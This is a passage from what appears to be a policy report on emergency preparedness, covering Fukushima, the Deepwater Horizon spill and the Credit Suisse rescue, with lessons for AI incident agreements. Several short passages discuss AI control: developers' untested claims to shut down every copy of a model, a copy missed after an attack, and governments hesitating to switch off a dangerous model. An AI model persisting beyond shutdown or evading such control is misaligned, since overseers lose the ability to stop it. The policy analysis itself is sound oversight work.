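In Kan's defence, somebody had to take over. The committee acknowledges that the off-site centre's failure forced the government to respond from the prime minister's office. Kan's visit to the plant apparently did not delay the release of pressure from Unit 1, although the committee thought someone else could have gone. Other investigations spread the blame more widely. An independent think tank's inquiry, covered in Scientific American's *Chaos among Officials Bedeviled Japan During 2011 Tsunami Disaster*, described conflict between TEPCO's leaders and Kan's emergency staff and faulted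 the government's warnings to the public. Parliament's commission, NAIIC, called the accident "profoundly manmade" and concluded that a better human response could have reduced its effects.

Kan's intervention was easier to justify for evacuation than for cooling. The off-site centre was supposed to coordinate the evacuation but couldn't, so ministers had to do it. Yoshida was in charge of cooling, and he still had his authority and a working video link to head office. If ministers had joined TEPCO's video conference on the first evening, they could have stayed informed without taking over his job. An AI agreement could make the same distinction in advance by specifying which decisions pass to someone else when a contact point fails and which stay with the company's engineers.

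### Why the annual drills did not help

Research on emergency exercises finds that they help people work together, but it is less clear that they reveal gaps in preparation. *Using exercises to improve public health preparedness in Asia, the Middle East and Africa* reports that countries that had rehearsed together said it improved their response to the 2009 influenza pandemic. But participants rated the exercises lowest for identifying important gaps, and earlier research also doubted that exercises adequately expose operational and logistical problems. *Major challenges and barriers for successful management of health exercises* cites gains in teamwork, knowledge and confidence, but these don't show that a team will perform better in a real emergency. *Systematic review on the current state of disaster preparation Simulation Exercises (SimEx)* points out that nobody has established whether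 the usual ways of assessing exercises work.

Drills held before the Fukushima accident had mixed results. Workers at the plant had practised evacuating about a week before the earthquake, so they knew the routes when they had to leave, and there was no major confusion. The government's annual drill included delegating authority to the off-site centre, but officials missed that step in March 2011. Everyone in the drill knew the step was coming because it was in the script, whereas in the emergency someone had to remember to ask a prime minister who was busy with other questions.

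The drills probably did not test the off-site centre's failure because the government's manual assumed the centre would work. A drill that follows such a manual takes place in a building with lights and telephones, so it does not reveal that a broken fuel pump can close the centre. Organisers could have switched off the telephones without warning or told the deputy minister that the roads were blocked. They may have avoided such tests partly because rehearsing the loss of the control centre would have alarmed the residents the plan was supposed to reassure. The committee describes a paradox in which people took efforts to improve safety as an admission that earlier practice had been unsafe.

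### Reforms since 2011

Japan replaced NISA with a new Nuclear Regulation Authority. According to the Cabinet Office, the authority alone now decides technical questions in an emergency, while ministries supply equipment and handle the area outside the plant under the prime minister's direction. This should prevent another dispute like the one over seawater. The Cabinet Office's *2025 Disaster Management White Paper* (2025) also describes stationing the authority's staff at the operator's head office during an emergency, so officials no longer need to improvise a joint headquarters. Since July 2015, the national headquarters for natural disasters and the one for nuclear accidents have shared a procedure for gathering information and making decisions when both happen at once.

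Drills have become more realistic. *Nuclear accident drill held in Japan* describes one at the Mihama plant, in which about 4,180 people practised responding to an earthquake that had disrupted a road. National drills at the Ohi and Shimane plants also combined a natural disaster with a nuclear accident. But at Ohi the participants kept in touch by teleconference, so the drill gives little evidence of how they would manage if those links failed. *Lessons From Fukushima* expresses doubt that the people responsible for nuclear safety have really begun to put the public's interests before those of the power companies.

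No Japanese plant has had a comparable accident since, so the evidence from real emergencies is indirect. The earthquake on the Noto Peninsula on 1 January 2024 came closest to a test of the nuclear plans. It blocked roads and destroyed houses in the region around the Shika nuclear plant, whose reactors had been idle since 2011. The plant released no dangerous radiation, but if it had, many residents could not have driven away or sheltered at home.

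## Deepwater Horizon, 2010: an approved spill plan and a command structure

In the Gulf of Mexico, BP lacked the means to do what its spill plan promised, although the people who were supposed to make decisions together could reach one another, unlike those in Japan eleven months later. On 20 April 2010, an explosion on the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon killed 11 people. Oil then flowed for 87 days from BP's Macondo well, 5,000 feet below the surface. The US Bureau of Ocean Energy Management (BOEM) puts the total at about 4.9 million barrels, or 206 million gallons.

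### Two layers of preparation

BP had a spill response plan, dated June 2009, for all its facilities in the Gulf of Mexico. The regulator, the Minerals Management Service (MMS), had approved it. The plan named two contractors that would supply ships, crews and skimmers (machines that collect oil from the water's surface), and described how BP would deal with the worst spill it could foresee.

This plan sat under the National Contingency Plan, a set of federal regulations. Congress ordered the government to strengthen those regulations in the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, after the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska. *Decision-Making Within the Unified Command*, a staff paper from the presidential National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill, explains how the national plan works. The company responsible for a spill pays for the response and does much of the work. It shares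 a "unified command" with federal and state officials, but a Coast Guard officer, the Federal On-Scene Coordinator, has final authority. If a spill substantially threatens public health or welfare, the coordinator must direct the whole response.

### What BP's plan promised

BP's spill plan included a scenario for an exploratory well, the kind that blew out. According to Legal Planet's *Another information gap in the Gulf* (2010), that scenario assumed up to 250,000 barrels a day, about four times the actual flow of roughly 60,000. Federal rules required BP to plan for a blowout lasting 30 days, which at that rate would have released 7.5 million barrels, more than Macondo did in 87 days. Critics still said BP had underestimated how large a spill could be. Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility (PEER), a watchdog group, called the plan's projections "wildly optimistic", and the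 Environmental Defense Fund (2010) quoted a worst case of 177,400 barrels in total, which came from a separate scenario.

The plan was wrong about how much oil BP could recover. It credited BP's contractors with skimmers that could collect almost 492,000 barrels a day, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill Incident Specific Preparedness Review (ISPR)* (2011). During the entire response, the whole fleet, including reinforcements from abroad, skimmed roughly 150,000 barrels, or about 3 percent of the oil. That is less than a third of what the plan expected in one day.

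Many of the skimmers could work only near the shore, and many could not operate in waves higher than three feet. For safety, ships could not skim within five miles of the well, and by the time the oil had drifted that far it was often too thin to collect. Spotter plane crews could see thick patches of oil but could not radio the skimming vessels directly.

Other parts of the plan were careless. An Associated Press analysis in HeraldNet's *BP's spill plans badly flawed, analysis shows* found that the plan listed a wildlife expert who had died in 2005, along with walruses and sea otters, which do not live in or near the Gulf. Mother Jones (2010) reported that a link for one equipment supplier led to a Japanese home-shopping site. A congressional hearing in June revealed that the same small Texas subcontractor had written plans for five oil companies. Four of those plans mentioned walruses and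 three listed the dead expert, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *Lawmakers Attack Plans Oil Companies Had in Place*.

### Why the regulator approved it

The errors suggest that nobody at MMS read the plan closely, but correcting the list of animals would not have helped BP collect more oil. The more serious problem was that the plan met the government's standards, which measured skimmers by their "effective daily recovery capacity". The U.S. Coast Guard review calls this rating highly inaccurate and unreliable, but by that measure BP's skimmers were more than adequate. BP gave no method or data for its figure of 250,000 barrels, so a reviewer could not have recalculated it.

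A sceptical reviewer could still have found a problem using simple arithmetic. The plan listed storage at sea for about 300,000 barrels of liquid. At the claimed collection rate, the tanks would have filled in 15 hours, and skimming would have stopped unless barges could empty them as fast as they filled.

The rules also did not require a company to explain how it would stop a blowout or capture oil at the seabed. The marine scientist Rick Steiner complained in HuffPost's *BP's Response Plan Was A Joke, Group Charges* that BP's 582-page plan did not cover how to stop a deepwater blowout. The New York Times' *Industry Claims of 'Proven' Technology Went Unchallenged at MMS* (2010) reports that most of about three dozen companies drilling in deep water had won approval with assurances similar to BP's.

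MMS also received no comments on BP's plan from the Coast Guard, which could comment on any company's plan under a 2007 agreement. Many Coast Guard officers with prominent positions in the response had never seen BP's plan. The government's plan for southeast Louisiana assumed that a blowout would release 10,000 to 20,000 barrels a day, a small fraction of BP's worst case, and nobody had reconciled the two figures.

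### The flow estimates and the failed top kill

BP first tried to close the blowout preventer, a 53-foot stack of valves on top of the well that should have sealed it. Engineers spent nearly ten days trying to close one of the valves, but because of an unrecorded modification, the control panel they were using operated a different one. The only proven alternative was to drill a relief well into the bottom of the Macondo well, which BP expected to take about 100 days, and all the other methods were improvised.

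Deepwater Horizon had a precedent in 1979, when a Mexican well called Ixtoc blew out in 160 feet of water and leaked for ten months. Engineers built a steel cap called the "sombrero", which eventually caught about a fifth of the oil. But oil companies came to believe that the risk of a deepwater blowout was essentially zero, so they did little to develop such caps. Legal Planet's *BP Deep Water Horizon Oil Commission Takes on All Sides* (2010) reports that when the Commission's staff asked five major companies what they had spent on clean-up technology, it was "difficult to pinpoint what resources, if any" they had devoted to it.

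Engineers also needed to know how fast the oil was flowing, and for weeks the official figure was far too low.

| Date | Official estimate, barrels a day | What BP was doing |
|---|---|---|
| 24 April | 1,000 | Trying to close the blowout preventer |
| 28 April | 5,000 | Preparing a steel dome to catch the oil |
| 27 May | 12,000 to 19,000 | Pumping mud into the well (the "top kill") |
| 10 June | 20,000 to 40,000 | Collecting up to 15,000 a day through a loose cap |
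| 15 June | 35,000 to 60,000 | Preparing a ship to burn another 10,000 a day |
| 2 August | 62,000 at first, falling to 53,000 | Well already closed |

Grist (2010) reports the Commission's finding that an early official figure for the flow was a rough guess by one government scientist who was not an expert on flow rates. Officials also dropped important qualifications. In April, government scientists estimated 5,000 to 10,000 barrels, but the coordinator announced that the flow could be "as much as" 5,000.

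The low estimates probably did not affect the clean-up much, because responders said they had prepared for the worst case throughout, but they mattered more to the effort to stop the leak. *Stopping the Spill*, another staff paper from the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill, describes how BP tried between 26 and 28 May to force the oil back down the well by pumping in heavy drilling mud. BP's vice president of engineering, Paul Tooms, told the commission's staff that this was unlikely to work if the flow exceeded 15,000 barrels a day. When the attempt began, the official estimate was still 5,000 barrels a day. The real flow was more than ten times as high, and the attempt failed.

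BP may then have misread the failure. The company thought the mud had probably escaped through weak points in the well's steel lining, but several government scientists later thought it more likely that the oil had been flowing fast enough to blow the mud back out. If the lining was leaking, closing the well at the top might push oil sideways through the rock and up through the seabed, where nobody could contain it. BP therefore shelved its next option, fitting a second blowout preventer and shutting the well. A bad estimate of the flow may have delayed the solution that eventually worked, though it is unclear by how long, because engineers still had to prepare the equipment.

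BP had given MMS a worst case of 162,000 barrels a day for this well, and MMS passed the figure to the Coast Guard early on, but the people fighting the blowout ignored it. Although the figure was too high, it would have made the top kill look hopeless. The U.S. Coast Guard review concludes that planners should have used BP's worst case when choosing how to contain the well, and should do so in future until they have a reliable measurement.

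### The government's dependence on BP

The government had legal authority over the well but could not have closed it. BP controlled the remotely operated vehicles working at the seabed and the movement of ships above them. MMS had at most five employees in Houston overseeing BP's engineers, and one of them missed more than half the meetings he was supposed to attend. When senior officials asked what MMS would do if the government took over, two employees each said it would hire a major oil company.

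This dependence mostly did less harm than it might have, because BP also wanted to stop the leak. BP spent freely, and one contractor recalled that if a machine shop would not put BP's work first, BP bought the shop. But BP's interests differed from the public's on estimating the flow, because the law allowed a penalty of $1,000 for each barrel spilled, or $3,000 in cases of gross negligence. The basic penalty would have been about $435 million at 5,000 barrels a day for 87 days, compared with about $4.9 billion at the final estimate, before any deduction for oil BP collected. The Coast Guard's reviewers found no evidence that anyone had deliberately lowered the estimates. Still, the government should have measured the flow itself from the start, though BP's control of the wellhead made that harder.

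Government oversight improved after the top kill failed. That night, BP's teams met behind closed doors to work out why, until an MMS director and a Coast Guard admiral walked in and said they had a right to be there. A team of scientists under Energy Secretary Steven Chu, who had no formal role in the national plan, began to challenge BP's assumptions. From 19 June, BP had to submit every containment decision for government review.

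Tooms complained that the scientists slowed the work, and some of the government's own engineers agreed that they could be a distraction. Three national laboratories spent time interpreting a pressure gauge that had probably frozen. But one of Chu's advisers suggested collecting oil through two side pipes on the blowout preventer, which BP later did. Governments would probably have the same difficulty with outside experts in an AI emergency, since the people who best understand a model work for the company that built it. If officials wait until the emergency to find independent experts, those experts will spend the first weeks learning the system.

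### A small agreement that kept the well closed

A capping stack, a smaller blowout preventer that BP bolted on top of the old one by 12 July, finally stopped the oil. Before closing its valves, BP and the government agreed what they would do at each level of pressure. A reading below 6,000 pounds per square inch would mean a serious leak into the rock, and BP would have to reopen the well within six hours. Above 7,500, the well could stay closed for the full 48 hours of the test. A reading between those levels would be ambiguous, and the well could stay closed for 24 hours.

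BP shut the valves on 15 July, and the pressure rose to just over 6,600 psi. One scientist calculated that about 3,500 barrels a day were leaking into the rock. By evening Chu's advisers agreed that BP should reopen the well. Admiral Kevin Cook then reminded officials that both sides had foreseen a reading like this and had agreed to wait 24 hours. Overnight Paul Hsieh, a government scientist in California, used a colleague's phone photograph of the readings to build a new model, which showed that the reservoir could have produced this pressure without a significant leak. The next morning officials kept the well closed, and BP never had to reopen it.

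This agreement was only days old, but it does better than BP's approved plan on the three tests of whether an agreement held: the parties triggered it, followed it, and probably acted differently because of it. Officials might have waited anyway, since BP lobbied to keep the well closed and the MMS director supported that, but the agreement gave them a reason to resist their own alarmed experts.

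The agreement's limits were also cautious enough to make waiting reasonable. Scientists had estimated that about 100,000 barrels would have to leak before oil reached the seabed, and the government had set the limit at 20,000. At 3,500 barrels a day, a leak would have taken almost six days to reach that limit. The people who would use the agreement had written it for this well, and they had an accurate gauge to check whether its thresholds had been crossed.

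### Governors, parishes and the national plan

Gulf Coast politicians departed from the National Contingency Plan almost immediately. The plan puts the federal government in charge, but the governors were familiar with the Stafford Act, the law for hurricanes and other disasters, under which a state leads and the federal government supports it. According to the National Commission's staff, all five Gulf governors replaced their states' designated coordinators with themselves. This slowed decisions in Louisiana because only the governor could speak for the state.

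State officials had signed the local plans beforehand, but senior people apparently never learned what was in them. When a Coast Guard officer showed one state official one of the plans, the official replied, "I didn't sign that." The officer took this to mean that nobody had ever explained the plan.

The worst quarrels were over boom, the floating barrier that keeps oil off a shoreline. Every community wanted some, so crews laid it in places where they expected no oil and in channels where the current made it useless. Some Louisiana parishes (counties) banned equipment from leaving, and officials threatened to arrest Coast Guard staff who moved it. BP made this worse by giving four states $25 million each outside the unified command. Some of the money bought boom that the command could no longer send where it was most needed.

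The federal government also departed from the plan. A regional team was supposed to make decisions on dispersants, chemicals that break up oil, but the head of the Environmental Protection Agency took over those decisions. In late May President Obama promised to triple the federal workforce on the spill, and Coast Guard staff had to write regular reports called "Status on Tripling". Some of this was a fair response to public anger at a slow start, but responders thought it spread people and equipment too thinly.

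### Why the command structure did better

Despite all this, the command structure mostly held. By mid-July it was coordinating about 44,000 people and more than 6,870 vessels. Many of the people interviewed by the Coast Guard's reviewers said it had worked as intended, and BP and Coast Guard staff cooperated well. The reviewers came from government agencies and had advisers from industry, so they had some reason to be generous. But the Commission's staff, who were more critical, also found that responders had carried out parts of the plan effectively.

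The command structure rested on law, money and regular use. A Coast Guard admiral had the legal authority to give BP orders. On 8 June he ordered it to build systems to collect the remaining oil, and BP produced a plan the next day. When the flow estimate rose, he told BP the plan was not enough, and BP revised it. BP paid its contractors directly, so crews did not have to wait for Congress for funds. Responders had used the same system for about 1,500 spills a year since 1990, so many already knew their roles.

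The effect of the government's orders at the well is harder to judge because BP had its own reasons to hurry. BP said that only a shortage of suitable ships limited how much oil it could collect. A Coast Guard official replied that BP had not considered ships on charter to other companies until the government pushed it to. If the official was right, the orders led BP to consider more ships than it had on its own.

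The parts of the structure that nobody had used before worked less well. Officials had never declared a "Spill of National Significance", which allows the Coast Guard to appoint a National Incident Commander. They took nine days to declare one, and the regulations contained so little about the commander's job that Admiral Thad Allen largely had to define it himself.

BP's own plan was also of some use. Its contracts sent ships to sea within days because they committed actual companies with crews, but no similar commitments backed its figures for oil recovery. *Contingency Planning* found no sign that anyone had run a full-scale test of BP's or the government's plans for a worst-case spill.

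### Fantasy documents

BP's plan looks like what the sociologist Lee Clarke calls a "fantasy document", which reassures people that somebody can manage a danger when nobody can. In *Mission Improbable*, Clarke examined the plans oil companies had made before the Exxon Valdez accident for cleaning up spills in Alaska's Prince William Sound, and found their strategies unrealistic. Grist (2010) interviewed him about BP three weeks after the explosion.

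Much of the case fits his account. Five companies submitted plans with the same reassuring language, and people who held senior posts in the response had never read BP's plan. BP also paired its large worst-case figure with a recovery capacity almost twice as large, which is more reassuring than a small spill would have been. Without that pairing, the large figure might count against him, because a company that wanted only to reassure might have chosen a smaller one.

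The references to walruses in the spill plan suggest that BP and its consultants may have been producing permit paperwork as cheaply as possible, without trying to persuade anyone. Clarke's theory better explains why MMS and the industry accepted such claims for years, while cost-cutting better explains why nobody corrected the text. Under either explanation, a regulator cannot solve the problem by asking for a longer document.

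Defenders of planning reply that it helps mainly by building relationships, so it can be useful even when the document is wrong. The Gulf response gives this some support. Coast Guard officers cooperated best with the companies and state specialists they already worked with, and worst with governors and parish leaders who had taken little part in planning. The one senior Homeland Security official who had joined a national spill exercise that March called the experience invaluable.

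But BP's plan did little to build these relationships. A subcontractor wrote it, MMS approved it, and the Coast Guard never reviewed it, so preparing it involved very few of the people who would have to work together in a spill. The reply supports joint planning by companies and officials much better than it supports a plan that a consultant writes to meet a filing requirement.

### Proof of capacity

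It would be better to approve dangerous work only after a company has shown it can do what its plan says. The National Commission's staff suggested requiring deepwater operators to demonstrate that they could respond to a blowout, and having outside experts review their plans for stopping one. The Coast Guard's reviewers wanted operators to hold standing contracts for equipment that could capture oil at the source. They had good evidence for this, since improvised devices at the seabed had collected about 17 percent of Macondo's oil, more than five times as much as all the skimmers.

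In November 2010 the Interior Department began asking deepwater operators to show that they had access to equipment for containing a blowout. Several large oil companies set up the Marine Well Containment Company to keep such equipment ready for its members. A 2016 federal rule went further and required operators to have access to capping stacks, containment domes, remotely operated vehicles and ships to capture the oil, and to keep the equipment tested. By contrast, the regulator's guidance on written plans in BSEE (2012) only "encourages" companies to describe their strategy for each worst case.

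An AI developer's safety framework could contain the same kind of untested claim, such as that the company can shut down every copy of a model within an hour. If a regulator had asked OpenAI to demonstrate a shutdown before July 2026, the company might have learned sooner that it could miss a copy, as it did after the Hugging Face attack.

Such proof is expensive, and BP had unusually large resources. The Commission's staff suggested that smaller operators could rely on bonds, insurance or membership of a consortium. Small AI developers could share a team of specialists and reserved computing power, as long as the team could handle two emergencies at once.

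## Credit Suisse, 2023: a resolution plan that authorities set aside

Unlike BP with its spill plan, the Swiss authorities could probably have carried out their plan for Credit Suisse, one of the world's largest banks, but they chose not to. Regulators had rehearsed part of it four months earlier, and by the evening of 18 March 2023 the plan was ready to sign. The next day the government instead used emergency powers to merge the bank with rival UBS.

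### How a resolution plan works

When an ordinary company fails, a court can freeze its debts and take months to work out who gets what. A large bank can't wait that long, because its customers need their money right away. Governments therefore rescued many banks with public money in 2008. Switzerland put up 68 billion Swiss francs to take bad assets off UBS, according to Nordmann (2025), a Social Democratic member of parliament.

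In 2011 the G20 countries endorsed a different method, called resolution, set out by the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates national financial authorities. The FSB's *2023 Bank Failures* (2023) explains that resolution means managing a failing bank so that its essential services continue and its investors, not taxpayers, bear the losses. The main tool is a "bail-in". Suppose a bank has assets worth 100 and owes 80 to depositors and 15 to bondholders, which leaves 5 for the shareholders. If the assets fall to 94, the bank owes 1 more than it has. In a bail-in, the regulator cancels the old shares and turns the bondholders' 15 into new shares. The bank then owes only the depositors' 80, which is 14 less than its assets, and the former bondholders own it.

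A regulator can do this over a weekend only if it has prepared for months. The bank must have issued enough bonds that the regulator can convert, and the FSB set a standard for the amount in 2015. Foreign regulators must also accept the conversion, since a global bank sells bonds under foreign laws. The home regulator and its main foreign counterparts therefore form a standing Crisis Management Group for each such bank and agree in writing on who does what.

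### The plan for Credit Suisse

In October 2022, after years of scandals and losses at Credit Suisse, a journalist's tweet about a large bank near collapse set off a run. Customers soon withdrew more than CHF 100 billion. The regulator, FINMA, began drafting a resolution order that month. In November it rehearsed valuing the bank's assets with Credit Suisse and the American and British authorities, using live data. The Swiss Parliamentary Investigation Committee's *Conduct of federal authorities in the context of the Credit Suisse crisis* (2024) credits this exercise with helping to make resolution a realistic option. FINMA cut the time it needed for a resolution from 7–10 days to 5.

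Under the plan, FINMA would cancel Credit Suisse's shares and its riskiest bonds, convert more than CHF 50 billion of other bonds into new shares and appoint new managers. The bank would reopen on Monday 20 March with capital equal to about 44 percent of its risk-weighted assets, far above the legal minimum. FINMA's chair had asked the banker Sergio Ermotti whether he would run it.

The plan still needed a source of cash. A bank with plenty of capital can fail if all its customers want their money at once, so the FSB recommended in 2016 that governments set up a "public liquidity backstop", a state-guaranteed loan facility for banks in resolution. FINMA and the central bank, the Swiss National Bank (SNB), wanted one by 2018 at the latest. The Swiss government, the Federal Council, agreed the outline of a bill only in spring 2022, and parliament had not passed it by December 2024. Using the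 resolution plan in 2023 would therefore have required an emergency law to finance it.

Officials considered introducing the backstop early, in November 2022, but held back partly because Credit Suisse feared the news would alarm the markets. The bank also declined emergency loans from the SNB three times that autumn, partly because it would have had to disclose them. It could have prepared more assets as security for such loans but did not, and the SNB had no power to require it to. An AI developer might also put off asking a government for help if its customers would learn from the request that something was wrong.

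### Five days in March

In March 2023 several American banks failed, and investors began to worry about other weak banks. On Wednesday 15 March the chairman of Saudi National Bank, a large shareholder in Credit Suisse, ruled out investing more, and withdrawals surged. The Swiss regulator FINMA and the Swiss National Bank announced that evening that Credit Suisse met its capital and liquidity requirements. At about 9 p.m. Credit Suisse asked for emergency loans, and the next day it received CHF 48 billion.

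The authorities had been working on a merger since noon on Wednesday, when the heads of the finance ministry, FINMA and the SNB decided to approach both banks. At 4 p.m. UBS presented a list of conditions. On Thursday the Federal Council issued an emergency ordinance that created the missing backstop and let the SNB lend without the usual security. It took effect at 7 p.m., but the government did not publish it until Sunday. The FSB argues that a backstop restores confidence partly because people know it exists, so this one could do very little to reassure people during those three days, although it could supply cash.

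UBS agreed in principle on Saturday afternoon, on condition that the state share the losses on assets it did not want. Credit Suisse's chairman learned only that evening that the price was CHF 1 billion, and the bank replied overnight that the terms were unacceptable. On Sunday morning officials told him that the bank would be liquidated if there was no deal, but hinted at a better price. They then offered a larger state guarantee if UBS paid more, and the two banks settled on CHF 3 billion in UBS shares. A revised ordinance removed the right of both banks' shareholders to vote on the merger. It also empowered FINMA to order Credit Suisse to write off its AT1 bonds, a type designed to absorb losses in a crisis.

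| | Prepared resolution | Merger |
|---|---|---|
| Shareholders | Lose everything | Receive CHF 3bn in UBS shares |
| AT1 bonds, face value about CHF 16bn | Written off | Written off |
| Other convertible bonds, more than CHF 50bn | Become shares in Credit Suisse | Keep their value as bonds |
| New state-backed or central bank lending | Up to CHF 100bn | Up to CHF 200bn in two facilities |
| State guarantee against losses | None, as there is no buyer | Up to CHF 9bn, after UBS bears the first CHF 5bn |
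| Emergency law | For the backstop | For both facilities, the guarantee, the shareholders' votes and the AT1 write-off |

Including the first loans, the authorities made CHF 257 billion available, of which Credit Suisse drew CHF 168 billion. It repaid everything, and UBS gave up the guarantee in August 2023 without claiming on it. The state therefore made a small profit from the fees, though nobody could have known that in March.

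### Whether the plan could have worked

The FSB concluded that resolution was "an executable alternative". Foreign regulators had received nearly final documents on the Saturday morning and confirmed that they were ready. The Expert Group on Banking Stability, a Swiss panel, reported that most of the foreign authorities and private institutions it interviewed saw much less danger of a global crisis than the SNB and the finance ministry did. Representatives of 13 large investors told the FSB in July 2023 that the market had expected a resolution and regarded Credit Suisse's troubles as specific to that bank.

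The Swiss authorities worried about what would happen if they carried out the plan, though they did not deny that they could. FINMA (2023) explains that the authorities considered the takeover faster and less risky. According to BusinessLive's *Switzerland was right to back Credit Suisse rescue plan, report notes* (2023), finance minister Karin Keller-Sutter did not want Switzerland to be the first country to experiment with closing a global bank. The SNB feared that losses on more than CHF 50 billion of bonds would spread panic among investors already shaken by the American bank failures.

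The plan also assumed that the bank would be short of capital, which a bail-in repairs, but Credit Suisse still met its capital requirements on the day it became unviable. Its customers were leaving because they no longer trusted it. The 44 percent capital ratio after a bail-in might have brought them back, or they might have taken the bail-in as proof that the bank was finished. A takeover by UBS offered reassurance that they could understand immediately.

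Converting bonds held by US investors posed another risk, because US law treats the conversion as a sale of securities, which the bank must register unless an exemption applies. The US regulator does not confirm exemptions beforehand, so Credit Suisse would have had to rely on its lawyers' opinion. FINMA had worked out an approach that it expected to comply with US law, but US officials thought the bank would struggle to compile the required disclosures over a weekend.

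Both sides had a stake in the answer, since the FSB wrote the international standard and the Swiss officials were defending a decision they had already taken. The evidence supports the FSB's view that the authorities could have signed and executed the plan. Nobody has evidence on whether depositors would have stayed, and the investors interviewed in July already knew that the merger had calmed the markets. The parliamentary committee considered the merger appropriate in the circumstances.

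FINMA later said it would have ordered the resolution on Sunday if the merger talks had failed. The committee found that three options were fully prepared (the takeover, the resolution and temporary state ownership), but it could not establish which the authorities would have used without a deal. They had apparently not agreed on a "Plan B". The two accounts are compatible, since FINMA could have been ready to act while the ministers who had to provide the cash were still undecided.

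Those ministers knew less than they should have. The officials in charge of operational planning discussed the results of the November exercise, but the senior committee above them did not. When Keller-Sutter took over the finance ministry in January, her predecessor had described the bank as stable, although withdrawals had continued over Christmas. The full Federal Council first heard what each option might cost on Saturday 18 March, and only orally. People with a day to decide may well prefer a merger they understand to a procedure that no country has tried on a bank of this size.

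Combining resolution with a takeover might have been better than either alone. FINMA could have imposed losses on shareholders and some bondholders first and then transferred the bank to UBS. The authorities had never planned for this because they thought a bank of Credit Suisse's size was too complex to transfer whole in a resolution, although UBS did take over the whole bank.

### The rulings on bonds, shares and bonuses

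Shareholders normally lose their money before bondholders do. In the merger, Credit Suisse's shareholders received CHF 3 billion, while holders of its AT1 bonds received nothing. FINMA maintains that the bonds' terms allowed a write-off once the state provided support.

In October 2025 the Federal Administrative Court ruled in a lead case that the write-off lacked a sufficient legal basis. FINMA and UBS appealed. Mondaq's *Credit Suisse AT1 Bonds* explains that the Federal Supreme Court suspended the ruling during the appeal, so the bonds remain worthless for now. The appeal was still pending in late October 2026, according to Bilanz's *Bundesgericht stützt Streichung der CS-Boni* (2026).

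Bondholders have had less success in the United States. In July 2026 an appeals court in New York upheld the dismissal of a claim for about $370 million, ruling that Switzerland had acted as a regulator and was therefore immune (Bluewin's *U.S. Court of Appeals Dismisses AT1 Lawsuit Against Switzerland*). Japanese investors have begun arbitration under a trade agreement. Khosa (2026) argues in *Credit Suisse AT1 Bonds* that the Swiss ruling strengthens such claims, but Khosa's law firm represents bondholders.

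The Supreme Court has supported the government on other parts of the rescue. In 2025 it dismissed two shareholder claims for damages. One couple had argued that Credit Suisse was worth about CHF 10 billion, so the government had in effect given UBS CHF 7 billion (CDBF). In its written reasons for the second judgment, published in September 2026, the court found that the conditions for emergency powers had been met. Bilanz's *Bundesgericht stützt Bundesrat bei CS-Notrecht* (2026) interprets the ruling as giving the government wide powers, though with a qualification.

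The court also ruled that the government could cancel promised but unpaid bonuses for the bank's senior staff. AWP's *Bundesgericht bestätigt Streichung von Boni für frühere CS-Kader* (2026) reports that the decision rested on an article of ordinary banking law for banks that receive state aid. The employees' pay plans had also included a warning that the bank might cancel bonuses. This small part of the prior arrangements therefore held, and a court enforced it three and a half years later. The ruling is a poor guide to the bond case, which depends on other legal provisions.

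The prepared resolution would also have wiped out the AT1 bondholders, but the shareholders would have lost everything too, which would have removed the bondholders' main complaint. The lawsuits over CHF 16 billion therefore arose partly because the authorities improvised, although a resolution would probably have led to lawsuits of its own.

### Why governments break sincere promises

Economists call a policy time-inconsistent if a government sincerely prefers it beforehand but will prefer something else when it has to carry it out. In an example with invented numbers, a government promises that investors will bear the losses if a large bank fails. Imposing those losses would cost the country 60 billion because of the panic it might cause, while a rescue would cost 40 billion. If investors expect to lose money, they watch the bank closely and charge it more for taking risks, so its chance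 of failing is 2 percent. If they expect a rescue, they stop watching, and the chance rises to 10 percent.

| What investors expect | Chance of failure | Average cost if the government imposes losses | Average cost if it rescues the bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losses | 2% | 2% × 60bn = 1.2bn | 2% × 40bn = 0.8bn |
| A rescue | 10% | 10% × 60bn = 6bn | 10% × 40bn = 4bn |

Before any failure, the government would much rather make a promise not to rescue the bank, have investors believe it, and keep it than have everyone expect a rescue. The first costs 1.2 billion on average and the second 4 billion. Once the bank has failed, though, keeping the promise costs 60 billion and a rescue costs 40 billion, so a rescue is cheaper whatever investors expected. Investors can work this out, so they discount the promise, and the country ends up with the average cost of 4 billion even though nobody lied.

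Switzerland fits this only in part. FINMA regards resolution as a last resort, so it never promised to use it when something else would stabilise a bank equally well. And if the 13 investors described the market's expectations correctly, investors had believed the threat. The AT1 bonds lend their account slight support, since they were trading at about a third of face value on the Friday before the merger. If investors did believe the threat, Switzerland got the cheapest outcome in the table, where investors expect losses and the government rescues the bank anyway. A government is unlikely to manage that twice. Nordmann, who sat on the parliamentary inquiry, already argues that big banks have an implicit state guarantee.

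Good preparation can make a promise credible even if ministers are no braver. If a ready backstop and several rehearsals reduced the cost of imposing losses from 60 to 35 billion, the government would prefer to keep its promise when a bank failed. Investors would then believe the promise, and the average cost would fall to 0.7 billion. But banks tend to fail when other banks are also shaky, which is when imposing losses is most dangerous.

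An AI agreement could have the same weakness. A government might sincerely promise to order a dangerous model switched off, then hesitate because hospitals and banks had come to depend on it. The developer would foresee this and take the threat less seriously. Requiring those hospitals and banks to keep a substitute ready would make a shutdown less disruptive and the threat therefore more believable. Promises of leniency can be time-inconsistent too, because officials who promise not to punish a company for reporting an incident may change their minds once they have read the report. Anthropic has more reason than most companies to worry about this after its dispute with the Pentagon.

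### What the preparation achieved

The resolution plan fails the first two of the three tests of whether an agreement held, because the authorities never activated it and so nobody followed it. It probably passes the third, which is whether it changed what the authorities did.

The clearest evidence is the backstop, which officials had spent months drafting for possible use in or outside a resolution. That is why the government could enact it within about a day of the crisis becoming acute. The merger depended on that money just as the resolution would have. Foreign regulators also knew the bank's condition and whom to call, and FINMA had told them about the possible merger as well as the resolution. FINMA's chief executive, Urban Angehrn, was defending his agency's work, but he was right that the authorities had options that did not exist ten years earlier (FINMA's annual report on the five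 most important Swiss banks, quoted by Swissinfo).

The plan's effect on the negotiation is harder to judge. Credit Suisse's shareholders would have received nothing in a resolution, so the threat of one should have made them accept almost any price. Yet the bank refused CHF 1 billion and got CHF 3 billion. If its directors had known that refusing would bring either CHF 3 billion or nothing, refusing would have made sense as long as they put the chance of nothing below two thirds. They did not know the final figure, but their refusal suggests that they doubted the authorities would carry out the threat. Officials encouraged that doubt by hinting at a higher price in the same meeting.

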